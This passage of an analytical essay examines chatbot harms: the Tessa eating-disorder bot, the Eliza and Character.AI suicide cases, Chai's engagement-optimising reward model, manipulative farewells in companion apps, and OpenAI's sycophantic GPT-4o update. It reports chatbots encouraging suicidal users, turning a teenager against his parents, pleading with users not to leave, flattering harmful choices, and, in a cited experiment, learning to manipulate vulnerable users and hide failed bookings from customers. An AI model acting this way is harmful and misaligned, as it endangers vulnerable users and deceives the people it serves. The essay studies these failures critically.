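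Generative chatbots can also be tested in trials. More than 70 specialists spent over 100,000 hours refining Therabot, a generative chatbot for mental health, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*. In a randomised trial, people who used it for four weeks had larger reductions in eating-disorder symptoms than people on a waiting list. That result would no longer apply if the developers replaced the underlying model. Commercial chatbots can change even while researchers are studying them. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* reports that Claude's answers about eating and weight seemed to grow more personable and sophisticated during data collection, and attributes this to updates.

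Thompson said in June 2023 that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all of its content. In October 2026 the "Get Help" menu on NEDA's website offered a screening tool, a treatment finder and advice on helping someone else, but no chatbot.

### Safeguards that would have fitted, and their price

The most direct safeguard is change control, a rule that the vendor may not change anything users will see until the charity and its clinicians approve it. Chan and colleagues had already seen the need for this in January 2020, when a system-wide reminder unexpectedly broke Tessa's opt-out function and a user who typed "STOP" kept getting messages. But under change control, even urgent repairs have to wait for approval. Cass would also have had to keep an old version running for one client while updating its other chatbots, and NEDA, which paid nothing for the service,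 had little leverage to demand that.

Re-testing a chatbot after every update can start with a fixed list of difficult messages, each sent several times if the replies vary. Any clinician writing this list for Tessa would have included a request for help losing weight. The test delays each release, and passing it proves little about questions that aren't on the list. Even OpenAI, with far greater resources, failed to catch a faulty ChatGPT update in 2025. A full trial is a stronger test, but the vendor may replace the system before a trial with six months of follow-up ends. I would run the short test after every change and require a new trial when the method of producing answers changes, as it did with Tessa.

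Limiting Tessa to a list of approved answers would have returned it to its original design, but such lists make a chatbot clumsy. When one user asked whether to eat when hungry or keep to three meals and two snacks, Tessa replied with a picture of a hunger scale. A language model could interpret the question and then choose from the approved answers, which would reduce such mismatches but not end them. In a survey by Sharp and Hu (2026), reported in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, 230 users rated JEM, a scripted bot, highly, although they chose to take part and people who had given up on it probably didn't.

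Clinicians should also read a sample of the conversations. Chan and colleagues recommended regular review even for a finished program. Their reviewers, who included supervised students, read 4,000 to 5,000 lines in two hours or less. At that pace, the 25,000 messages of the holiday weekend would have taken about ten to twelve hours. NEDA said traffic had risen by 600 per cent, so a normal weekend's messages would have taken less than two hours.

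Reviewing conversations reduces users' privacy, and one user asked Tessa whether anyone else would know what she told it. Reviewers also find a bad answer only after someone has read it. Rauws says that Cass could fix flaws in less than an hour once users pointed them out, but a person with an eating disorder who asks how to lose weight may welcome the answer and never report it.

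## Companion characters and suicide: Chai's Eliza and Character.AI

People use companion chatbots mainly for company, whereas AskVet and NEDA offered VERA and Tessa as sources of information. Chai and Replika, two of the larger companion apps, have millions of active users, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). An earlier study found that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. Two early cases, the deaths of a Belgian man in his thirties and a 14-year-old boy in Florida, drew attention to what a companion may write to somebody who wants to die.

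### Six weeks with Eliza

In La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023), a Belgian woman the newspaper calls Claire described the death of her husband, "Pierre", a health researcher with whom she had two young children. About two years earlier, he had become anxious about climate change. He set aside his doctorate, withdrew from his family, turned to religion and came to believe that only technology, and AI in particular, could prevent disaster. He then started talking to Eliza, a character on the Chai app. He told Claire that it was a chatbot, and at first she paid little attention. Six weeks later, he died by suicide.

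The interview appeared on 28 March 2023. Claire's husband had died a few weeks earlier, but she would not give the date, so the usual statement that he died in March may be slightly wrong.

His family found the conversations on his computer and phone, and La Libre's reporters read them. The conversations are much better evidence than one conference talk, although the newspaper printed only extracts. Eliza agreed with nearly all of Pierre's reasoning and never contradicted him. It also introduced its own ideas. When he worried about his wife and children, it wrote that they were dead. It claimed that he loved it more than he loved Claire, and promised that they would live together "as one person, in paradise". Pierre suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet.

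In their last exchange, Eliza asked why he had not killed himself sooner if he wanted to die. It also referred to an earlier overdose, so he had probably told it about a suicide attempt. It asked whether he still wanted to join it, and he said yes. He asked for a hug, and its last reply was "Certainly". It never tried to dissuade him, according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*.

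Later retellings have simplified the story. The Markup (2023) presents the sentence about paradise as Eliza's answer to his suicidal thoughts. In La Libre's account, the sentence follows the exchange about whether he loved Claire or Eliza more, and the reporters do not say what he had just written.

Sycophancy explains only part of this. It would explain a chatbot agreeing with Pierre's despair about the climate, but not inventing the deaths of his family or presenting itself as a rival to his wife. Those replies read more like the plot of a romance, which a model can learn from fiction.

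Claire is convinced that her husband would still be alive if not for Eliza, and a psychiatrist who saw him from time to time agreed. They knew him well, but he had been unwell for much longer than six weeks. About a year before, Claire had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep or treat him. The logs support the narrower conclusion that he told the chatbot he wanted to die, and it neither discouraged him nor directed him to anyone who could help.

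### What Chai changed

After hearing of the death, Chai added a notice to its app that would show a helpful text underneath when a user discussed something unsafe, as social networks do. Fox News' *Artificial intelligence could put jobs in jeopardy* quotes co-founder William Beauchamp, who told Vice that his team had "worked around the clock" on the feature. He put the number of users at five million.

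Vice's reporters then tried the app, and a bot still described ways to die when they explicitly asked for help with suicide. A notice under a reply leaves the reply unchanged, so Pierre would still have seen the chatbot he confided in most ask whether he wanted to join it, with a telephone number below the message. To change that message, Chai would have needed a classifier that blocked the reply and took the character out of its role.

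### Sewell Setzer and the character he loved

Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022, lets users invent characters and publish them for others to talk to. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, spent several months talking to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October.

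Most public information about the relationship comes from her complaint. She alleges that her son became intensely attached to the character and increasingly isolated, that the relationship was sexually and emotionally abusive, and that the chatbot encouraged him to take his own life. The chatbot allegedly told him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love" in their final conversations, after he had expressed suicidal thoughts.

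Those words don't mention death, so a filter that searched each message for dangerous words would let them through, and in most conversations that would be correct. They become dangerous only in combination with what the boy had written earlier. The model may well have been continuing a love scene in which a woman calls her lover back, while he read "home" as a place he could reach by dying. A human actor would have dropped the part as soon as a child mentioned suicide. Companion chatbots need a rule that makes them do the same, because they are otherwise designed to stay in character.

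A judge let the case proceed in May 2025, but the parties settled before trial in January 2026, so no court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to the death. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, had died by suicide three months before Sewell, after telling a different Character.AI character about her suicidal thoughts.

### A complaint from Texas about a teenager and his parents

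Garcia's lawyers filed a second complaint in December 2024, for two Texas families. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit*, a report by NPR, describes the allegations. One child was nine when she first used the service, which exposed her to "hypersexualized content". The other, a 17-year-old, had complained to a character about limits on his screen time. The character allegedly replied that it was sometimes not surprised to read of children killing their parents after years of abuse, and added, "I just have no hope for your parents". A character also told him that self-harm "felt good", and his parents allege that he then harmed himself.

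In the message about parents, the character treated a rule about screen time as comparable to a decade of abuse, though it did not tell the boy to kill anyone. It also set itself against the boy's family, as Eliza had in its remarks about Claire. A teenager who believes his parents don't love him is less likely to tell them what the chatbot has been writing.

Character.AI's logs pose an unusual problem as evidence because users can rewrite a character's replies, though the service marks these replies as edited. The families' lawyers say none of the messages they cite has that mark. The company holds the originals and could check this.

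Character.AI would not discuss the lawsuit. A spokesperson said the company gives teenagers a separate model and limits what characters can say to them, which makes "sensitive or suggestive content" less likely. The families also sued Google, which replied that it is a separate company. Google reportedly spent nearly $3 billion to rehire Character.AI's founders and license its technology.

### From warnings to a ban

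After Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide-prevention line when they mention self-harm. Each conversation also carried a line telling the user to treat everything the character says as fiction. The disclaimer is meant to correct the belief that the character is real, but it isn't clear that either user believed this. Pierre had told his wife that Eliza was a chatbot, and the other character, a queen with dragons, was obviously fictional. People can become attached to a character they know isn't real, just as they cry at films.

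In December 2024 Character.AI added filters on what teenagers write and read, and a reminder after an hour of continuous use. Some users complained that the characters had become bland and too restricted. In October 2025 the company gave up on making open-ended chat safe enough for minors, and from 25 November it barred anyone under 18 from talking to its characters. Teenagers could still read their old conversations and make videos and images.

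A ban avoids the difficulty of detecting danger in a romantic conversation, but it depends on the company knowing a user's age. It would not have helped Pierre, and it doesn't protect teenagers who use other services. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that several of these services gave bad replies to researchers posing as young people in crisis. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and potential liabilities from litigation among its reasons.

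### How a chatbot learns to keep people talking

Chai earns more when people stay longer, and its researchers published a method for keeping them longer in the same month as Claire's interview. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, a small open language model, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue had made its replies dull.

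To train a reward model, they then needed labelled replies. Paying people to rank replies is slow and expensive, so they took the labels from users' behaviour. In the version they settled on, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. If the user left before that, it counted as a failure. From millions of such examples the reward model learned to estimate

score = probability that the user keeps talking, given this reply and the conversation so far.

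At each turn the chatbot generated four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. The training affected only which reply the app sent and did not change the chatbot's own model.

Suppose a user writes that everyone would be better off without him, and the chatbot drafts three replies. The drafts and scores are invented.

| Draft reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "Please ring a suicide helpline now. Someone there can help you tonight." | 0.48 |
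| "That sounds unbearable. What happened today?" | 0.79 |
| "Don't leave me. Nobody understands me the way you do." | 0.86 |

The app sends the third reply. A score of 0.48 means that after similar replies in the past, about 48 users in 100 kept talking. Some of the other 52 may have left to call the helpline, which is the best outcome. The labels don't distinguish them from users who left because they were bored, so the more often a referral leads users to call, the lower it scores, even if nobody at the company intends this.

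Generating more drafts for the reward model to choose from makes the problem worse. If one draft in 20 is clingy and the reward model always scores clingy drafts highest, a system that writes only one draft will send a clingy reply 5 per cent of the time. With four drafts the figure is 18.5 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴), and with 16 it is 56 per cent.

The method worked as Chai intended. In a 30-day test on new users, a reward model that predicted whether people would continue lengthened conversations by about 24 per cent and raised the share still using the app on day 30 by 12 per cent. Another model, which predicted whether users would continue and not ask for a different reply, lengthened conversations by only 17 per cent but raised retention by 30 per cent. Conversation length is therefore a poor guide even to whether people want to come back. The exact figures should be treated with some caution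 because the published text still has the letter X in several places where a number belongs.

It is plausible, but not known, that Eliza used such a reward model during Pierre's six weeks. Chai was testing its reward models on live users, and Belga News Agency names GPT-J, the model in Chai's experiments, as the one behind Eliza, although La Libre attributed the character to ChatGPT technology. The logs alone can't confirm that a reward model was used, because a model trained on novels might have written the same lines without any selection. The link is even weaker for Character.AI. Users there rate replies with one to four stars, and the ratings affect later replies, but the claim that the company designed the service to be addictive is Garcia's allegation.

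### An experiment on targeted manipulation

Selection can only choose among responses the model already writes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when users' approval changes the model itself. Training chatbots to manipulate real people would be unethical, so the team had language models play the users. They mainly studied Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters that its developer had already trained to behave safely.

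In each round, the chatbot answered thousands of simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of replies they had approved and less likely to give the kinds they had rejected. In one set of conversations, the users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, theft or violence. They approved replies that encouraged them, and within a few rounds the chatbot was giving that encouragement.

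A model trained on users who all reward the same thing will unsurprisingly learn to provide it. Williams and colleagues therefore made 98 per cent of the users sensible, so that they approved of good advice, and had only 2 per cent reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart from how their messages described them. It kept giving the 98 per cent appropriate advice but encouraged the rest to do things that would hurt them. In the main version, the descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or overdependent, but the researchers report that the result held without that hint.

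A company could easily miss this. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The team also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the model trained with that share of vulnerable users scored no worse than the original.

The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which would have falsely reassured the developer. They then had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but not reliably, because the chatbot could still learn from borderline cases that the filter missed.

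In a separate task, the chatbot had learned to lie about failed travel bookings. The filter stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to hide the failures by talking customers out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Simulated users approve more predictably than people do, and each therapy conversation was a single exchange, whereas Pierre talked with Eliza for six weeks. The models were also small and are now old, although the team saw similar behaviour in a second family of models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that approval from a few vulnerable users can be enough to teach a model to harm them, but it doesn't show that any company's product has learned to do this.

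### What companion apps write when a user says goodbye

Engagement is easiest to observe when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that people said goodbye in 11 to 23 per cent of conversations in three sets of real logs, and more often after long conversations. They then tested six popular apps by making four exchanges of small talk and sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

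| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The study's best-known figure, 37 per cent, is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31 per cent. Only the apps' replies were real in the 1,200 exchanges that the abstract calls "real farewells". GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the small talk, and the researchers supplied the goodbyes.

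The definition of manipulation is broad. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"), which friends also say to each other. Replies in which the character physically held the user back or refused to let them go were rarer, at about one farewell in 20 across the five apps. But the user and the character were strangers who had exchanged only a few pleasantries, so even the mild replies show that the characters pleaded with users to stay by default.

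Engagement training may not explain all of this behavior. Chai, the only company known to have published such a method, had the lowest rate of the five in the table. Chai may have changed its system in the two years between the papers, and the researchers picked different characters on different apps, so the comparison is imperfect. But the pleading may come simply from system prompts that cast the model as a devoted partner.

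De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pleading works by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave a randomly chosen reply, either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines.

People who got the polite reply stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. The most effective line was a hook, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who got it stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The time people stayed therefore rose about sixfold. The often-repeated claim that such tactics raise engagement up to 14 times roughly fits only the number of messages, which was close to zero with the polite reply. The participants said goodbye because the study told them to, so some may not have needed to leave.

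Participants stayed out of curiosity or irritation, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed for enjoyment. In a sample of those who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings. The line most like Eliza's, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", had the weakest effect, and one participant told the chatbot that it was going to stop existing.

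That result shouldn't reassure anyone about long relationships with a chatbot. In a follow-up, the hook worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation, but Sewell spent months with his character. The researchers point out that guilt usually requires some closeness, and they did not test people who were in love with a chatbot or suicidal. They also did not measure any injury, and keeping a stranger online for another minute is very different from encouraging someone to die.

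In a last experiment, people who read the needy and coercive lines were much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, while those who read the hook were no more inclined to do so than those who read a neutral goodbye. This suggests that a company that watched for complaints would drop the lines people dislike and keep the hook, which works best. Curiosity is less likely to keep people in the chat if they suspect that the chatbot is trying to manipulate them, according to a 2026 summary by the HBS AI Institute.

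### Users who say that companions help them

Many users would say their companion does them good, and some research supports them. De Freitas and other colleagues had earlier found that talking to a companion relieves loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In that work, 314 participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The relief may be real, but a week is too short to show whether people later see less of their friends, as Garcia alleges her son did.

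Stanford researchers surveyed about 1,000 students who used Replika, and 30 of them said that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. 404 Media calls the paper a "glowing review" and notes that someone apparently speaking for Replika promoted it to users as the app's "first Stanford study". Replika's commercial interest doesn't make the students wrong, but their statements, like Claire's, are sincere beliefs about what would have happened without the chatbot. The survey had no comparison group, and it could not reach anyone who had died or had quit the app in disgust.

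Replika also sent suicidal users a link to a prevention line at the time of the study, while Eliza apparently gave Pierre nothing of the kind. Both results could therefore be accurate, and a companion that interrupts the fiction to direct people to help might keep much of the benefit. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign lonely people to such a companion or to another form of company, follow them for many months, and have clinicians on call throughout.

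Users' attachment also makes these products hard to withdraw. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users described something like grief. Character.AI gave teenage users about four weeks' notice that they would lose characters some of them loved, and a sudden end was probably riskiest for those who were most attached.

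## An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable (April 2025)

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it made ChatGPT flatter people too much. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, not as a companion, and 500 million people were using it every week. OpenAI explained the mistake in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In both, the company was unusually open about how a commercial chatbot is trained, and it had little reason to invent a fault in its own product.

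### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It did not publicise the change much because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday, users' complaints and its own monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt late that night, which altered the replies quickly because it required no retraining. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its first account of what happened on 29 April and its second on 2 May.

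The fault went beyond compliments. OpenAI writes that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### What users posted, and what anyone verified

In the best-known exchange, a Reddit user said they had told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication, and that it replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." Gerken's BBC article *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the exchange. CNN (2025) gave a slightly different wording, in which the user also mentioned a "spiritual awakening journey". Both reports rely on what a user said online.

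Other users posted stranger examples. One told ChatGPT they had sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster, and it replied that this was not wrong, "just revealing". Another said it had praised them for getting angry at someone who asked for directions. When a user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it said the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and got them.

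No news organisation appears to have checked any of these screenshots against the original chat. OpenAI confirmed the general behaviour but no particular reply. At least three of the examples were jokes or deliberate tests, though these can still show what the system would write. The medication exchange may have been sincere, but nothing public shows whether the user had really stopped or which drug it was, and ChatGPT apparently didn't ask. Stopping some psychiatric drugs suddenly can cause withdrawal or a severe relapse, so a pharmacist would have wanted to know the drug before congratulating the user.

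### How an added reward can favour praise

When OpenAI trains a model, it scores each reply with several reward signals at once. Different signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules, and whether users like it. OpenAI has not published the formula that combines them. The simplest possibility is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

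Each r is one signal's score for a reply, and each w is the weight that OpenAI gives that signal. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose a user writes that he has stopped his medication, and the model drafts two replies. One asks which drug it was and urges him to call the doctor who prescribed it, and the other congratulates him. The scores and weights in this example are invented.

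| | Primary signal | Clarity | Thumbs | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the update | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | | |
| Weight after the update | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | | |
| Careful reply | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | **0.78** | 0.59 |
| Congratulations | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.46 | **0.63** |

Before the update, the careful reply scores much higher than the congratulatory one. Afterwards the congratulatory reply scores higher, although neither reply has changed and the primary signal still has the largest weight. The careful reply leads by 0.4 on the primary signal and trails by 0.6 on thumbs feedback, so the ranking flips once the weight on thumbs feedback exceeds two-thirds of the weight on the primary signal.

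In the same example, testing each change separately could miss the problem. If OpenAI had only added the thumbs signal at 0.4 and left the primary signal at 0.8, the careful reply would still have won, because two-thirds of 0.8 is 0.53. It would also have won if OpenAI had only cut the primary signal to 0.5. The ranking flips only when the two changes are combined. OpenAI says something similar happened, since each change "had looked beneficial individually". It also suspects that ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

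Thumbs-down ratings are somewhat useful because they usually mean something went wrong. But people rate a reply soon after reading it. A man who has just stopped taking his pills may feel encouraged and give a thumbs-up, and if he relapses three weeks later, his rating will still be positive. Chai's engagement scores had a similar weakness, but Chai used them only to choose among drafts, while OpenAI used its ratings to change the model itself.

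### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI describes four kinds of checks before a release of this sort.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus some questions on suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Tone, helpfulness and judgement | Some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off |
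| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests that could decide a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Its rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

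In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The test was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' approval, and a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will probably do well on a test that counts them. Four employees told the Times that the candidate that became the April update, known inside OpenAI as HH, did very well and that users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

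Once everybody had the update, its most vocal users hated it. People who complain on social media may not be typical, but repetition may also have played a part, since a compliment can please someone rating a single reply and irritate them after a weekend of similar ones. In its first account, OpenAI conceded that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Average ratings can also hide harm to a few vulnerable users, like those in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

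OpenAI's and the Times's accounts of the staff testing don't quite match. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Either way, OpenAI had a warning from people whose job was to notice such problems, and it released the update because the numbers looked good, a decision it has since described as "the wrong call".

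A test for sycophancy might not have settled whether the model was too agreeable. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what such tests would have shown if the company had run them. The answer depends on the test, because a model can correct a user who thinks London is the capital of France and still praise him for quitting his medication.

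### What OpenAI changed, and what stayed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good, which addresses the April decision. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI makes these announcements, but not how much weight it now gives to testers' doubts.

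The rollback returned users to a version released in late March, called GG internally, that was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI described its responses as "more balanced", but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Lawsuits have since linked several deaths to GPT-4o, but they concern the model over many months, not only those few days in April.

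Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that its newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement", and that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. But daily return was one of the measures on which HH had won.

### What agreement does to people

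The April screenshots show little about how agreement affects users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, measured how often models endorse what users do and then tested the effect on people.

Researchers sent three sets of messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o. The first contained 3,027 general requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Voters on the forum had decided that each of these posters had behaved badly. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The researchers used another language model to classify whether each reply explicitly endorsed the user's action.

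The study's headline result is that models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, though most readers will take it to mean about one and a half times as often. The human endorsement rate for the Reddit posts was zero, and nothing can be 49 per cent more than zero. Stanford University (2026) says the figure applies to the general questions, where the gap was 48, and the Reddit posts, where it was 51. If these gaps are in percentage points, models endorsed the user in about 87 per cent of replies to general questions, compared with 39 per cent for humans.

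These rates cover only replies that took a side. A typical model gave an explicit verdict on 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements and endorsed 47 per cent of those, or roughly one in ten of all the statements. The remaining replies weren't all safe, since a chatbot can help with a bad plan without commenting on it. For the Reddit test, the researchers selected posts that voters had condemned, so every disagreement with the voters counts as sycophancy, and random verdicts would favour the poster half the time. Separating flattery from poor judgement also requires knowing how often the same models condemn people whom the voters cleared.

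The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit voters had blamed them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with a chatbot that was set either to side with them or not to. The agreeable version endorsed people about as often as commercial systems do. All participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

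| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The table shows the average rating with the agreeable reply minus that with the critical one. The effect on real conflicts was smaller but clear: agreeable replies left participants about a quarter more convinced they were right and a tenth less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement. The agreeable replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may explain part of the effect.

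The study had no neutral condition, so it can't show how much of each gap came from agreement making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Some participants in the live chats may also have been right about their conflict, in which case becoming more convinced would do no harm. The study measured stated intentions after one conversation about a fairly minor quarrel, so it supports only a cautious inference about someone who talks to a chatbot every day about stopping a drug.

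Participants rated the quality of replies that agreed with them 9 to 15 per cent higher and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. Many called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer told CNN that users can ask a chatbot to challenge what they say. That is sensible, but people who already think they are getting a fair opinion have little reason to ask.

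### Training a model to sound warmer

OpenAI's update changed many things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell which of them caused the errors. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), a study in *Nature*, tested a single change, training models to reply more warmly. The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models of various sizes on the rewritten replies.

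The warm models made more mistakes on questions with known answers. Their error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief ("I think the answer is London") and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which overstates the average effect on plain questions.

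According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), most models asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack reply that this is a myth, while a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" to one. Someone with chest pain could take that as a reason to wait before seeking help.

To check whether retraining itself had damaged the models, the researchers trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Shorter answers explained little of the effect. Most of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and all refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only those tests would have seen nothing wrong, much as OpenAI saw nothing wrong in most of its automated tests.

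The researchers used only supervised fine-tuning, without user ratings. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that example replies can make a model more agreeable before preference training begins. The training replies did not need to contain errors to have this effect, because in human writing a gentle tone often goes with a reluctance to contradict, and a model may learn both.

The tests used questions with right answers, which most requests for personal advice don't have. GPT-4o also graded the answers, although people checked a sample of its grades. Companies have more elaborate training methods, and those methods may avoid some of the damage. The makers of small companion apps probably use a method similar to this one.

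### The case for a warm chatbot

People sometimes need comfort more than correction, as when a widow writes that she should have called the ambulance sooner. Agreement can also be right, for instance when a woman asks whether she should leave a partner who hits her. Cheng and colleagues accept that endorsing the user is not always harmful in everyday advice. If a developer only reduced how often a chatbot endorses users, it could start arguing with people who have made a good decision.

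Acknowledging a feeling without approving a plan is difficult. A chatbot could tell the man who stopped his pills that side effects are miserable and that wanting to be rid of them makes sense, and then ask what he was taking. Cheng and colleagues found that this combination can work. When they kept the verdict the same and varied the tone, a warm reply influenced people's judgements no more than a neutral one, but whether the reply took their side did matter. Making an agreeable chatbot sound colder would therefore not remove the harm, and a chatbot can disagree without being curt.

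Yet the *Nature* study suggests that ordinary training does not separate warmth from agreement. A developer who asks only for a warmer tone may also get more agreement, especially with sad users, who are the most likely to want warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind disagreement like those a skilled therapist might give. They tested neither remedy and call it an open question whether a model can be both warm and accurate.

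When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less validating model, in August 2025, some users missed the old model's warmth. The Star's *The day ChatGPT went cold* (2025) describes the disappointment of Markus Schmidt, a composer in Paris who had started using ChatGPT that July to identify flowers and was soon telling it about traumas from his youth. Others said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again, and later let users choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly".

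Letting users choose a personality respects what adults want, but it also lets the people who most need to be contradicted choose the version least likely to contradict them. It may also make answers somewhat less accurate. In the *Nature* study, telling a model in its system prompt to be warmer sometimes led to the same errors as training it to be warmer, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

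In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users who had stayed with it objected again. Their grief is evidence that the model gave them something they valued. It doesn't show that the model was good for them, because participants in the *Science* study also preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise. OpenAI could have helped attached users find other support before retiring the model, but keeping it available would have prolonged the risk to people whose dangerous plans it encouraged.

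### Are newer models less sycophantic?

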